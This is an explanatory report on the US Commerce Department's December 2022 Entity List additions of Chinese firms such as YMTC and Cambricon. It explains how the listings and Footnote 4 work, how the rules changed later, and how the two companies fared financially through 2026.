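# The December 2022 US Entity List additions: YMTC, Cambricon and the other Chinese entities

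## What the December 2022 rule did, and to whom

On 15 December 2022 the US Commerce Department announced 36 additions to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that no one may supply with specified US-controlled goods, software or technology without a license. Thirty-five of the new entries were listed under China and one under Japan. The best known were Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), Cambricon and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). YMTC is China's leading maker of NAND flash, memory that keeps data without power. Cambricon designs chips for artificial intelligence, and SMEE builds lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The others included military research institutes and a maker of surveillance equipment.

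The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued the rule. Ten weeks earlier, it had restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole, so some of the 36 entities already faced those controls, which work differently from the Entity List.

### How the Entity List works

BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022), the text of the rule, states that to list a party, the government must have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts," that the party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A company can be listed without having broken any law. The rule gives a few sentences of reasons for each group of entities but does not include the underlying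 evidence.

A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce (which chairs it), State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides on changes to the list. It can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove or modify one, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed. Export control law exempts these rules from advance notice and public comment. The December 2022 rule took effect on 16 December, a day after it was announced, with an allowance for goods already on their way to port.

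A supplier must apply for a license before shipping to a listed company. All 36 entries cover every item "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), from office computers to etching machines. These items include goods shipped from the United States, American goods already abroad, and some goods made elsewhere. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve, and most exceptions to the license requirement do not apply. A listed company can still sell its products and buy anything the regulations do not cover.

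The controls of 7 October 2022 start from the product and its use. BIS (2022) required licenses to send advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking machines to China. It also required a license for certain controlled items if the supplier knows they are meant for a Chinese supercomputer. For chip production, it covered any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if the supplier knows the item will help make chips at a Chinese fab (a chip factory) that works beyond set technical thresholds. For NAND flash, the threshold is 128 layers of memory cells. US citizens, residents and companies also need a license to support such production in China, even when all the goods involved are foreign.

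The October rule's restrictions don't depend on who the buyer is. A Chinese fab making simple chips could still order most American equipment under that rule, whereas a listed company needs a license for the same equipment whatever it makes. For a firm already past the thresholds, such as YMTC, the listing added less than it might seem, because supplies for its advanced production already needed a license, also under a presumption of denial. The listing extended that requirement to the whole company, including any work below the thresholds.

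### The 36 entries

BIS's press release, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), sorts the listed names by the reason for adding them. The table below adds a rough count of separate organizations, based on the names and addresses in the rule. It also shows which groups received Footnote 4, a designation that extends the license requirement to many goods made outside the United States.

| Stated ground | Entries | Separate organizations (approx.) | Footnote 4 |
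|---|---|---|---|
| AI-chip entities tied to the military | 21 | 6 | Yes |
| Acquiring US items for military modernization (SMEE and a Shanghai research center) | 2 | 2 | No |
| Hypersonics, missiles and related work | 7 | 7 | No |
| Risk of diversion to other listed parties | 4 | 3 | No |
| Supply to Iranian drone and missile production | 1 | 1 | No |
| Surveillance and repression in Xinjiang | 1 | 1 | No |
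| **Total** | **36** | **20** | **21 entries** |

BIS described the 21 as major entities in AI-chip research, manufacturing and sales that are, or have close ties to, government organizations supporting the Chinese military. BIS said only that SMEE and the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Research and Development Center had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items in support of military modernization. The group of seven includes an aviation institute for composite structures. BIS linked the group to work on hypersonic vehicles, to radomes for ballistic missiles (the covers that protect a radar antenna while letting its signal through) and to software for modeling weapons.

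In the four diversion cases, BIS acted on what the companies might do and did not accuse any of them of a past violation. It saw a risk that PXW Semiconductor, a Shenzhen foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), would pass goods to a listed party, which the rule does not name. For YMTC, its Japanese subsidiary and Hefei Core Storage, BIS named the possible recipients, including the telecoms company Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. BIS did not accuse YMTC of working for the military in the rule.

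Hefei Core Storage is little known. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES described it as a chip-design team with nearly 300 technical staff, and reported that people close to the company were surprised by its listing. Other sources told the paper that Washington's real target was a processor the team was developing, but that is speculation, and the rule mentions no such target. The Taiwanese firm Phison, a former investor, had already sold its entire stake, according to Han and Shen in *Phison claims no stake in Hefei CoreStorage*.

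BIS listed two companies each on its own grounds, for conduct it says took place. BIS says Beijing UniStrong helped to export American electronics illegally to Iran for military drones and missile systems. It says Tiandy Technologies was implicated in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and also enabled Iran's Revolutionary Guard to procure American goods.

The 36 entries represent far fewer than 36 separate companies. Ten of the 21 AI-chip entries carry Cambricon's name: the parent in Beijing, two units in Nanjing, and one each in Shanghai, Suzhou, Kunshan, Hefei, Xi'an, Xiong'an and Hong Kong. Seven more carry the name of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military electronics group, its 28th institute in Nanjing, or LES, the institute's apparent affiliate. Several of the seven also share street addresses. One LES equipment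 company, for example, lists the institute's own address on Houbiaoying Road. Shared names and addresses suggest common ownership but don't prove it, and the only evidence linking CETC Cloud, one of the seven, to the group is its name.

Of the remaining four, one is the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and another is a laboratory with an address at the National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had listed years before. The last two, Nanjing Aixi and Guangdong Qinzhi, are little-known entities that might belong to one of the larger groups, but it isn't clear from their entries. The 21 entities therefore represent about six organizations, perhaps fewer, and the 36 represent about 20.

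Tallies of "Chinese firms listed" therefore depend heavily on how finely BIS divides a group. In an extreme case, the same rule gave separate entries to 12 subordinate bodies of CETC's 13th institute that had been listed within the institute's own entry since 2018. The official figure of 36 excludes these 12, so a comparison of the list before and after the rule would show 48 new entries for some 20 newly restricted organizations. TechNode's *US adds 36 Chinese firms to trade blacklist including YMTC* (2022) is typical of press reports in treating entries as firms and counting all 36 as Chinese. One of the 36, YMTC's Tokyo subsidiary, has a Chinese parent but is listed under Japan.

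### What Footnote 4 blocks

A foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, which US rules would not normally cover on that basis alone. Footnote 4 applies one such rule to a named entity. BIS had created the footnote in the October 2022 rule and assigned it to 28 Chinese parties already on the list, mostly supercomputing centers, universities and chip designers. BIS reasoned that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, so ordinary controls would miss them.

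The rule has two conditions, and both must hold.

1. **The product.** Either the item is the direct product of certain listed US technology or software, or it comes from a plant where a major component, such as a key production machine, is itself the direct product of such technology or software.
2. **The buyer.** The supplier knows that a Footnote 4 entity is a party to the deal, as purchaser, consignee or end user, or that the item will go into something the entity makes, buys or orders.

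If both hold, the item is subject to the EAR even if it never enters the United States. The supplier then needs a license, and BIS reviews applications involving the 21 entities under a presumption of denial.

If Cambricon orders chips from a foundry in Taiwan, the foundry needs a license, which it will probably not get. The chips meet the first condition because the foundry, like other advanced foundries, uses American-designed machines. The second is met because Cambricon is the purchaser. The license requirement applies to modest chips as well as powerful AI processors. YMTC's listing has no Footnote 4, so it does not cover a chip made in Taiwan with little or no American content. If YMTC orders a simple controller chip of this kind from the same foundry, the foundry can fill the order unless another control, such as the October rule on advanced chips, applies to that chip.

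Suppose YMTC wants an etching machine that a Japanese company designs and builds in Japan. The listing requires a license for that sale only if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the machine's value, generally 25 percent for China. An American competitor would need a license to ship YMTC a similar machine, as would anyone sending it American spare parts. If a Footnote 4 entity ordered the Japanese machine, the sale would need a license even below that share if the machine's design drew directly on the listed US technology, or if the factory that built it relied on equipment that did.

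The difference matters because the companies buy different things. Cambricon has no fab and must order its chips from a foundry, and Footnote 4 covers those orders. YMTC runs its own fabs and needs machines. Its listing, without Footnote 4, cut off American suppliers of those machines but left much of the foreign supply open. SMEE and PXW were in the same legal position as YMTC in December 2022.

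### The Unverified List and Beijing's response

YMTC and SMEE had both been on the Unverified List, which names parties whose use of US goods BIS has been unable to check. Such checks in China depend on the Chinese government's cooperation. In October 2022, BIS said that a government's sustained refusal to allow checks could be enough to put a company on the Entity List, so one might naturally assume that the two firms were added for this reason.

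BIS stated that it listed both "for reasons not related to the prevention of an end-use check." It removed them from the Unverified List only because it does not keep a name on that list and the Entity List at the same time. BIS did move nine Russian parties from the Unverified List to the Entity List that day because of blocked checks.

A second rule, issued the same day, removed 36 names from the Unverified List, a number easily confused with the 36 additions to the Entity List. The total adds up if the 36 were the 26 parties BIS had cleared (25 Chinese and one Pakistani), the nine Russian parties, and SMEE. The first rule had already removed YMTC from the Unverified List.

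The Chinese government had cooperated in the checks that cleared the 25, but it opposed the wider policy. On 12 December it had opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization over the October controls, and after the new listings its embassy in Washington accused the United States of economic coercion and abusing export controls.

### Changes to the entries since 2022

The largest later change came on 2 December 2024, when BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 entities and modified 14 existing entries. Two of the 14, PXW and the Shanghai research center, dated from December 2022. Both received a new mark, Footnote 5, which BIS uses for parties involved in making advanced chips or at risk of becoming involved. YMTC, SMEE and Cambricon were not among the 14.

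Footnote 5 closes much of the gap for foreign toolmakers. It covers foreign-made chipmaking equipment, and Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that it reaches a machine just because it contains a chip produced with American-designed equipment. Nearly every modern tool contains one. The exemptions are wide, though. A Japanese or Dutch company shipping from home generally needs no US license, while a Taiwanese company shipping from Taiwan does. A companion rule applied similar terms to the most advanced tools bound for any buyer in China, so it covered YMTC without any change to the company's Entity List entry.

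BIS has continued to use Footnote 4 for chip designers, and in January 2025 applied it to another group that included Sophgo (BIS, 2025). Newer controls on goods and uses have reduced the difference in how US rules treat listed and unlisted designers. The rules now treat certain advanced logic chips as restricted unless the foundry can show otherwise, and a rule of 19 November 2026 left foundries fewer ways to do so when the designer lacks US approval. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists this among the rule's main changes, none of which alters the December 2022 entries.

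As of December 2026, the Cambricon and CETC entries carry Footnote 4, and the entries for PXW and the Shanghai research center carry Footnote 5. YMTC and SMEE are still listed without a footnote, as they were in 2022.

A pending rule change could largely eliminate the counting problem. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending Entity List restrictions to unnamed companies that are at least half owned by listed parties. Under it, an entry for Cambricon's parent company would cover its majority-owned subsidiaries without naming them. BIS suspended the rule that November for one year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (DIGITIMES, 2026) linked the extension to the trade truce. Until then, a subsidiary is not restricted under the Entity List merely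 because its parent is listed.

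## YMTC: cutbacks in 2023, record profit in 2026

YMTC had almost caught up with its foreign rivals by the time the United States restricted its supplies. In 2018 it could make only 32-layer memory chips, while the leading manufacturers were selling chips with 92 or 96 layers. By 2020 it was mass-producing 128-layer chips, and in the third quarter of 2022 it released one with an estimated 232. According to *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions* (2022), from the news service of TrendForce, a market-research firm that tracks memory chips, YMTC had then matched the big international makers, at least in number of layers.

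The company was planning a second fab in Wuhan, its home city. Apple had finished testing YMTC's memory in 2022 but suspended its plan to buy any under US political pressure, according to KrASIA's *YMTC parent seeks USD 4.9 billion Shanghai IPO on AI memory boom*, a republished Nikkei Asia article.

### Before and after the listing

Several of the setbacks associated with the Entity List came before BIS listed YMTC on 15 December 2022. Simon Yang, chief executive since 2016, stepped down just before the October 2022 controls. Within days of the controls, press reports citing unnamed sources said American toolmakers were pulling their staff out of YMTC's fab and pausing support for machines already there. On 24 October the *Financial Times* reported that YMTC had let a number of core employees with US citizenship resign to avoid breaking the new limits on what Americans could do for advanced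 Chinese fabs. TrendForce noted that some of them had helped develop the company's manufacturing process. Apple's change of mind about YMTC also dates from that October.

The cutbacks followed in early 2023. According to press reports, YMTC was preparing to lay off up to 10% of its nearly 6,000 staff and was canceling up to 70% of its orders with Naura, a Chinese maker of chipmaking tools. The reports, which again relied on unnamed sources, also described a delay to the second fab.

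The Naura cancellations are puzzling, since no US rule stopped YMTC from buying Chinese machines. YMTC may have canceled because a production line needs a complete set of tools, and Chinese machines for some steps are useless if the American machines for other steps are unavailable. It may also have been short of cash, because memory prices were collapsing at the time. The reports fit either explanation.

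### TrendForce's forecast as a test

TrendForce's *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* (2022), published the day after the listing, was the gloomiest prominent forecast for the company. It predicted that YMTC's output, measured in bits of storage, would fall by 7% in 2023. TrendForce had originally expected growth of 60%, then cut that to 18% before the listing. It also expected YMTC to struggle to raise its yield (the share of chips that work) on 128-layer and 232-layer products, fall behind on cost and lose market share. It thought YMTC might have to leave the 3D NAND market by 2024.

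The two revisions give a rough idea of how much weight forecasters put on the listing at the time. TrendForce cut its estimate by 67 percentage points in all, 42 before BIS listed YMTC and 25 in response to the listing. It did not say how much of the first cut was due to the October controls and how much to weak demand.

Better evidence on what followed comes from the preliminary prospectus that YMTC's parent company filed in August 2026 for a share offering. The table combines prospectus figures reported in Nordqvist's *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge* (2026), Zheng's (郑) *长存控股第一季度净利润超300亿元，研发费用率低于行业均值* (2026), and TrendForce's *YMTC Eyes Record RMB 33B STAR Market IPO Fundraising* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the goods.

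| Period | Revenue (bn yuan) | Net profit (bn yuan) | Gross margin | Share of capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.74 | −19.18 | 5.45% | 94.42% |
| 2024 | 45.20 | 6.77 | 32.49% | – |
| 2025 | 63.18 | 14.21 | 35.30% | 97.91% |
| January–March 2026 | 47.04 | 33.38 | 76.77% | 98.02% |

These figures can't confirm or rule out the 7% fall in output, because they give revenue, which moves with prices, and don't include bits shipped or market share for 2023 and 2024. The fab used 94% of its capacity in 2023, but if it couldn't expand, it could still have missed its growth targets by a wide margin.

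The forecast for 2024 was wrong. YMTC was still making 3D NAND, its revenue rose by 141% and it made its first annual profit. Rising prices account for some of that growth, but its gross margin also rose from 5% to 32%, which is unusual for a company leaving the market. Its technology did not stagnate either, as it introduced a new generation of its chip design that year.

The predicted loss of market share had reversed by 2026 at the latest. Counterpoint, another research firm, put YMTC at 14% of world NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026. Zheng reported that this was its first appearance in the top three. Samsung had about 25%, and SK Hynix and its affiliate had 22%. YMTC ranked only fifth by revenue, because it sells mostly to consumer markets and sells relatively little of the expensive storage that data centers buy. YMTC is still on the Entity List, although TrendForce had suggested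 that it would need to get off the list to avoid decline.

TrendForce's forecast about foreign customers was more accurate. It reported in December 2022 that PC makers outside China had stopped testing YMTC's drives and expected the company to be confined largely to mainland China. YMTC acknowledged in its 2026 prospectus that its overseas business was limited. In *长存控股闯关IPO*, an analysis of the filing for the Chinese magazine *Caijing*, Zhou (周, 2026) attributed part of the difficulty overseas to geopolitics and concluded that the company's revenue depends heavily on large domestic buyers. The Entity List doesn't prohibit buying from YMTC, so customers who stayed away after the listing did so out of caution about supply or politics.

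### How YMTC kept going

YMTC needed patient investors because its loss in a single year exceeded its revenue, and most of its investors were public bodies. Two companies backed by Hubei province and Wuhan city hold just over half of YMTC's parent company. China's national chip fund holds about another 23% through its first and second phases.

The accounts show that the company needed outside money. Nordqvist reports that the group spent 96.39 billion yuan on plant, equipment and other long-term assets between January 2023 and March 2026. Over the same period, its profits minus its losses came to 35.2 billion. It also recorded 50.95 billion in depreciation and amortization, which are costs that use no new cash. Together these come to a little over 86 billion, about 10 billion less than it spent. Almost all of the profit came in the last three months, so the gap was much wider for most of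 the period. The calculation leaves out changes in inventories and unpaid bills, and it doesn't show how much of the outside money came from shareholders and how much from loans.

YMTC needed machines as well as money. It kept the equipment delivered before October 2022, and the 94% capacity figure for 2023 suggests that most of it kept running after the American engineers left. Its listing also left it able to buy many Japanese and Dutch machines, even after the rules tightened in December 2024. How much YMTC bought this way, or had stockpiled, is not public.

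According to press reports in 2026, Chinese suppliers were providing more than half the equipment for YMTC's third fab. That would be a large change from when the company reportedly canceled most of its Naura orders. But the fab would still need foreign tools for some steps, and those tools may be the hardest to replace, especially in lithography, where Chinese toolmakers are weakest.

YMTC also had a design that rivals took seriously, called Xtacking. The company makes the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the two face to face. Each wafer can be made with the process that suits it, and the control circuits take up less room beside the cells, so a chip can hold more data with the same number of layers. This matters under export controls because each added layer makes the deep holes through the stack harder to etch, and American companies were leading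 suppliers of the etching machines.

Xtacking helps explain why YMTC had competitive products to sell when prices recovered, but it predates the restrictions, so it can't by itself explain the turn from loss to profit. With the version introduced in 2022, YMTC became one of the first companies to offer chips with more than 200 layers, and a fourth version followed in 2024. In 2025 YMTC signed a patent cross-licensing deal with a leading foreign chipmaker, according to JRJ's (金融界) *长江存储科创板IPO审核状态变更为“已问询”，距受理仅9个工作日* (2026). It is still fighting the American memory maker Micron in court over patents.

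### How much of the 2026 profit was price

In the first quarter of 2026, YMTC's parent earned more than twice its profit for all of 2025. The average price of its NAND products was 172.72% above the 2025 average. At 2025 prices, the quarter's revenue of 47.04 billion yuan would have been about 17 billion, compared with 15.8 billion in an average quarter of 2025. On this estimate, YMTC sold only about 9% more than in a typical quarter of 2025, and higher prices accounted for the other 30 billion yuan of revenue.

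The margins also reflect the price rise. With a gross margin of 76.77%, the goods YMTC sold that quarter cost about 10.9 billion yuan to make. Without the price rise, revenue would have been 17 billion yuan, and the same costs would have left a margin of about 37%, close to the 35% YMTC earned in 2025.

The estimate is crude. YMTC sells bare memory chips, phone storage and finished drives, so its average price can change with the mix. The price of memory chips alone rose by 218%. The parent also earns some income from other work, such as packaging chips for customers, although YMTC accounts for more than 90% of group revenue, according to Hwang (황, 2026), in *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진*. Customers might have ordered different amounts at lower prices, but YMTC was already using 98% of its capacity and had little more to sell them.

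The previous slump contributed a good deal to the shortage behind these prices. Zhou describes how Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron cut investment in ordinary NAND during the losses of 2022 and 2023 and moved money into other kinds of memory. New fabs take two or three years to build, so supply was short when AI data centers began buying storage in bulk. TrendForce expects NAND supply to loosen in the second half of 2027 if consumer demand keeps weakening, although wide use of AI agents could make up for the lost demand.

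### YMTC in late 2026

Press reports in 2026 put YMTC's capacity at about 200,000 wafers a month. The company is expanding that capacity and has reportedly sent customers samples of low-power DRAM, the working memory used in phones. Selling it would put YMTC in competition with CXMT, the leading Chinese producer.

The third fab belongs to a new company that YMTC and a Hubei investment vehicle set up in September 2025 with 20.72 billion yuan, according to *长鑫IPO在即，长存“拍马追赶”* in Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报). The December 2022 rule predates the company, and while BIS's rule on affiliates is suspended, YMTC's listing does not automatically extend to it. But a supplier who knows that YMTC is a party to the sale still needs a license, and the October 2022 controls apply to advanced NAND production regardless of who owns the fab.

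In May 2026, YMTC's parent began formal preparations to sell shares (Liu, 2026, *Inside YMTC's IPO plans*). It wants to raise 33 billion yuan on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, with 20.8 billion going to upgrade production lines and 12.2 billion to research. The exchange accepted the application on 21 August and had sent its first questions by 3 September, only nine working days later. At last report, the offering still needed the exchange's approval and registration with China's securities regulator.

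The parent is not on the Entity List. The Pentagon later named YMTC a Chinese military company, but this second US designation does not require anyone to get an export license. YMTC has sued to have it removed, and KrASIA found that the prospectus does not address it. The prospectus ranks trade restrictions third among the company-specific risks, behind constant investment needs and falling prices. The accounts suggest that this ranking is about right, although a company trying to sell shares has reason to play down a political risk.

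### What the listing explains

The worldwide slump is enough to explain why YMTC made almost nothing on its sales in 2023, since competitors that were free to buy American tools were also losing money. The slump does not so easily explain the size of YMTC's loss. A gross margin of 5.45% on 18.74 billion yuan of revenue is a gross profit of about 1 billion, and Zheng gives research spending of 4.31 billion, which leaves roughly 16 billion yuan of losses from other causes. Interest and write-downs of unsold stock are obvious candidates. Another is the cost of buildings and equipment that were not yet producing anything, which the restrictions could have increased by delaying the second fab. The reported figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

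The October controls probably mattered more than the listing. They already covered supplies for YMTC's main products, and they came before the American staff and suppliers left. Few, if any, of YMTC's reported cutbacks can be explained only by the listing. The listing did extend the restrictions to the rest of the company and made it harder for suppliers and customers to treat the trouble as temporary.

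The limits of the export rules explain YMTC's recovery better than loose licensing does, since even strict licensing could not have stopped sales of foreign machines that needed no license. Some critics of US policy blame the recovery on BIS for approving too many sales. That can't be checked directly because BIS does not publish its decisions by company, but YMTC would have had less reason to fill its third fab with untried Chinese machines if it could easily have bought American ones.

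The restrictions together very likely reduced YMTC's capacity, but how much of that was due to the listing is unknown, and it may have been very little. The delay to the second fab supports the argument that the listing worked and that YMTC would have been larger without it. At first-quarter 2026 prices, 10% more output would have added something like 4.7 billion yuan in sales over three months. But Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also cut back on NAND during the slump, and YMTC might have delayed its fab anyway after losing 19 billion yuan in a year. Even without the listing, the October controls would have kept American tools out of a second fab making its newest chips.

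The same difficulty affects the claim that the listing pushed YMTC toward Chinese tools, because the October controls gave YMTC and other Chinese memory makers the same reason to switch. CXMT is a useful comparison because BIS left it out of the December 2022 rule. The match is loose, since CXMT makes DRAM, which has a different market and different technical thresholds. But it went through the same slump and boom, and Beijing had similar ambitions for it. CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan in its own Shanghai offering in July 2026 and then became the most valuable company listed in mainland China or Hong Kong.

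## Cambricon: from losses to record sales

The listing restricted Cambricon much more than YMTC, which could still buy many foreign machines, because Cambricon owns no fab and Footnote 4 covers its orders from foreign foundries. Cambricon lost money for two more years, then made its first annual profit in 2025, when its revenue was almost nine times that of 2022.

### Origins and products

Chen Tianshi, who had been a researcher at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded Cambricon (寒武纪) in March 2016 with Zhongke Suanyuan, which manages investments for the institute. Until March 2020 the company's registered office was a room at the institute's address on Kexueyuan South Road. The company sold shares in Shanghai in July 2020. The notes to its 2024 accounts, 寒武纪's *财务报表附注* (2025), record the founding and the share sale.

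BIS listed the institute in the same rule and gave it the same footnote. BIS did not name the military-linked government organizations it cited in listing Cambricon, but the institute is an obvious candidate to be one of them.

Cambricon's annual report for 2025 (寒武纪, *2025年年度报告*, 2026) shows that Nanjing Aixi, an obscure name in the December 2022 rule, is a wholly owned subsidiary. Cambricon therefore accounts for at least 11 of the 36 entries. In 2025 it closed its Hong Kong unit, which was on the Entity List, and set up two companies, in Hohhot and Beijing, that the 2022 rule does not name.

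Cambricon's first products were processor designs that other companies built into their own chips. These designs are in more than 100 million phones and other devices. Cambricon lost Huawei, a key customer, and moved into accelerators, the data-center chips that train and run AI models. According to TrendForce, TSMC of Taiwan made one of these, the Siyuan 290, on its 7-nanometer process (a smaller number generally means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same space). The chip came with 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly.

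### What Footnote 4 cut off

Cambricon's 2020 prospectus shows that the company relied heavily on foreign suppliers. TSMC was its main foundry, the American companies Cadence and Synopsys supplied design software, and Arm of Britain supplied ready-made circuit designs. According to Yicai Global, nearly 70% of Cambricon's purchasing went to American and Taiwanese companies.

Right after the listing, Lin predicted in *US adds 36 Chinese entities into Entity List, including YMTC* that TSMC would have to stop making 16-nanometer chips for Cambricon. Lin also expected Cambricon to find no foundry outside China for the 7-nanometer chip it had developed, and to lose updates to its design software.

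Footnote 4 mainly affected the foundry's production of Cambricon's simpler chips, since the October 2022 controls already covered the most powerful ones. An ordinary listing would have been enough to restrict the American design software, although a company can keep using its existing versions for a while.

The footnote also covered foreign-made HBM. In December 2024 BIS restricted HBM sales to China generally, and since then the listing has added little to Cambricon's difficulty obtaining memory.

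### Losses before and after the listing

The table uses Cambricon's own figures for 2023 to 2025. The 2022 results come from a broker's report, *寒武纪（688256.SH）* (陈, 吴 and colleagues, 2023), and the 2021 results are calculated from the changes it gives. The customer shares for 2021 and 2022 come from TMTPost's *China's Chipmaker Cambricon Posts First Losses Narrow as AI Demand Booms*.

| Year | Revenue (m yuan) | Net profit (m yuan) | Revenue from top five customers |
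|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 721 | −825 | 88.60% |
| 2022 | 729 | −1,257 | 84.94% |
| 2023 | 709 | −848 | 92.36% |
| 2024 | 1,174 | −452 | 94.63% |
| 2025 | 6,497 | 2,059 | 88.66% |

The biggest loss came in 2022, and the listing took effect only two weeks before the end of that year. Cambricon had warned in May, in its reply to questions from the stock exchange, *关于公司2021年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函回复公告* (2022), that its losses might grow because revenue did not cover research and staff. It also said customers were used to Nvidia's software and would face costs in switching. The brokers blamed the wider loss on research spending and disappointing sales of some products.

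Cambricon's sales of processor designs and of "edge" chips, which go into equipment outside data centers, were already falling steeply in 2022. By 2025 edge products brought in only 3.4 million yuan, and designs and software 2.3 million. Cambricon has kept both product lines in its catalog.

In 2023, Cambricon's first full year on the list, revenue fell by 3% and the loss narrowed by a third. A staff share plan described in a notice from 寒武纪 (2023) had set a 2023 target of 1.66 billion yuan for chips, cards and training servers, but the company's total revenue was less than half that. But Cambricon had also missed the plan's 2022 target of 789 million yuan, and nearly all of that year came before the listing.

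Other Chinese chip designers also did badly in 2023. Che reported in *China's top fabless chip firms estimate big 2023 losses* that Loongson expected a 31% fall in revenue and a loss of 310 million yuan, after a profit the year before. Loongson is a poor comparison because BIS listed it too, in March 2023, but analysts blamed narrow product ranges as well as US sanctions.

Cambricon played down the listing. In its 2022 report, it said the effect on research had been limited and that it expected no significant harm to its results, because it had developed its core technology itself. But a company that owns its chip designs still needs a foundry to make the chips, and Cambricon acknowledged in the same report that changing suppliers would cost money in the long run. Its 2025 report still describes the listing as a supply risk.

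The accounts show little sign that Cambricon cut back on research. Research spending fell slightly, from about 1.12 billion yuan in 2023 to 1.07 billion in 2024, then rose again. Investors helped pay for it. According to 寒武纪's *关于公司2025年度募集资金存放、管理与实际使用情况的专项报告* (2026), the company raised 1.67 billion yuan in April 2023, less than four months after it was added to the Entity List. Its operations used 2.2 billion yuan in cash over 2023 and 2024. When it sold more shares in 2025, the price had risen from 121 yuan to 1,195.

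### Why sales took off

Cambricon had seven consecutive profitable quarters up to June 2026 (Li, 2026, *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges*), so it turned profitable in the last quarter of 2024. TrendForce reports that the newer Siyuan 590 chip had entered volume production one quarter earlier. The recovery therefore began just before the Chinese company DeepSeek released the AI model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Most of the growth came after the release, and Yeo and Li (2025), in *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek*, linked it to the release. Cambricon earned 1.03 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, after losing 533 million in the same period a year earlier.

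Cambricon sold 117,436 chips and cards in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, while revenue rose to 5.5 times its 2024 level. Revenue per unit grew by about 80%, to roughly 55,000 yuan. Gross margin stayed near 55%, which suggests that customers were buying a more expensive product. By contrast, YMTC's 2026 profit came mainly from higher prices for similar goods.

A few buyers accounted for nearly all of this. The largest spent 1.70 billion yuan in 2025 and the next largest 1.40 billion. Cambricon described four of its top five customers as new that year but did not name them. Those four provided about 70% of revenue. Chinese media identify ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the main buyer. *Cambricon's Q1 revenue hits 423 million*, published by Tom's Hardware, cites a report in the Chinese magazine *Caixin* that ByteDance ordered about 200,000 Siyuan 590s in advance.

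Peddie (2026), in *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand*, wrote that one customer accounted for roughly 80% of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025. That would be about 2.3 billion yuan, more than the company's largest reported customer spent in the whole year. Both figures can be right only if the customer Peddie described bought through several intermediaries, such as server makers.

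These companies would once have bought from Nvidia. Peddie writes that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from a peak near 95% to below 60%, and that analysts at the brokerage Bernstein think it could drop to about 8%. US restrictions started the decline, but Chinese policy now contributes to it. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that only Huawei and Cambricon were on a government-approved procurement list for AI hardware, and that Nvidia was still not on it even though Washington had eased its restrictions.

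Direct subsidies were much less important. Cambricon recorded 263 million yuan of government grants as non-recurring income in 2025, equal to about 13% of its net profit. Grants mattered more in 2024, when the company's loss would have been nearly 50% larger without the 217 million yuan it received.

### Who makes the chips, and how good they are

Cambricon does not name its foundry or its largest supplier, which received 4.20 billion yuan in 2025, or 55% of Cambricon's purchases. TrendForce estimates that SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the Siyuan 590 on a process roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7-nanometer generation. If so, Cambricon replaced TSMC with a foundry that is itself on the Entity List and needs licenses for many of the tools it would use to expand.

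TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* gives a yield of only 20% for the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. Other outlets repeat the number, but it seems to come from a single Bloomberg report. A yield this low is compatible with Cambricon's healthy margins, because each chip sold in 2025 brought in about 55,000 yuan and cost about 25,000 to produce.

Large chips are especially hard to make on an immature process, since a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks this is why Huawei shrank the two main pieces of silicon in its Ascend 950 from about 665 square millimeters each to about 400. Many of the pieces in Huawei's previous chip reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Huawei and Cambricon therefore compete for the same production lines.

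There is little evidence of how well Cambricon's chips perform, and there seems to be no public test that compares its current chips on equal terms with Nvidia's or with a version of the Ascend 950 due in late 2026. That version has 144 gigabytes of memory and can move 4 terabytes of data a second. Peddie judges that Chinese processors in general are multiple generations behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which date from 2024. TrendForce's *China GPU Race Intensifies* mentions supply disruption in late 2025 and a reported delay of the Siyuan 690 to the second half of 2026.

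### The 100-billion-yuan target

In the first nine months of 2026, Cambricon's revenue rose by 107% to 9.53 billion yuan and its net profit by 131% to 3.72 billion. Zheng (郑, 2026) reported in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* that when the company published these results, it drew attention to its target of at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue from 2026 to 2028.

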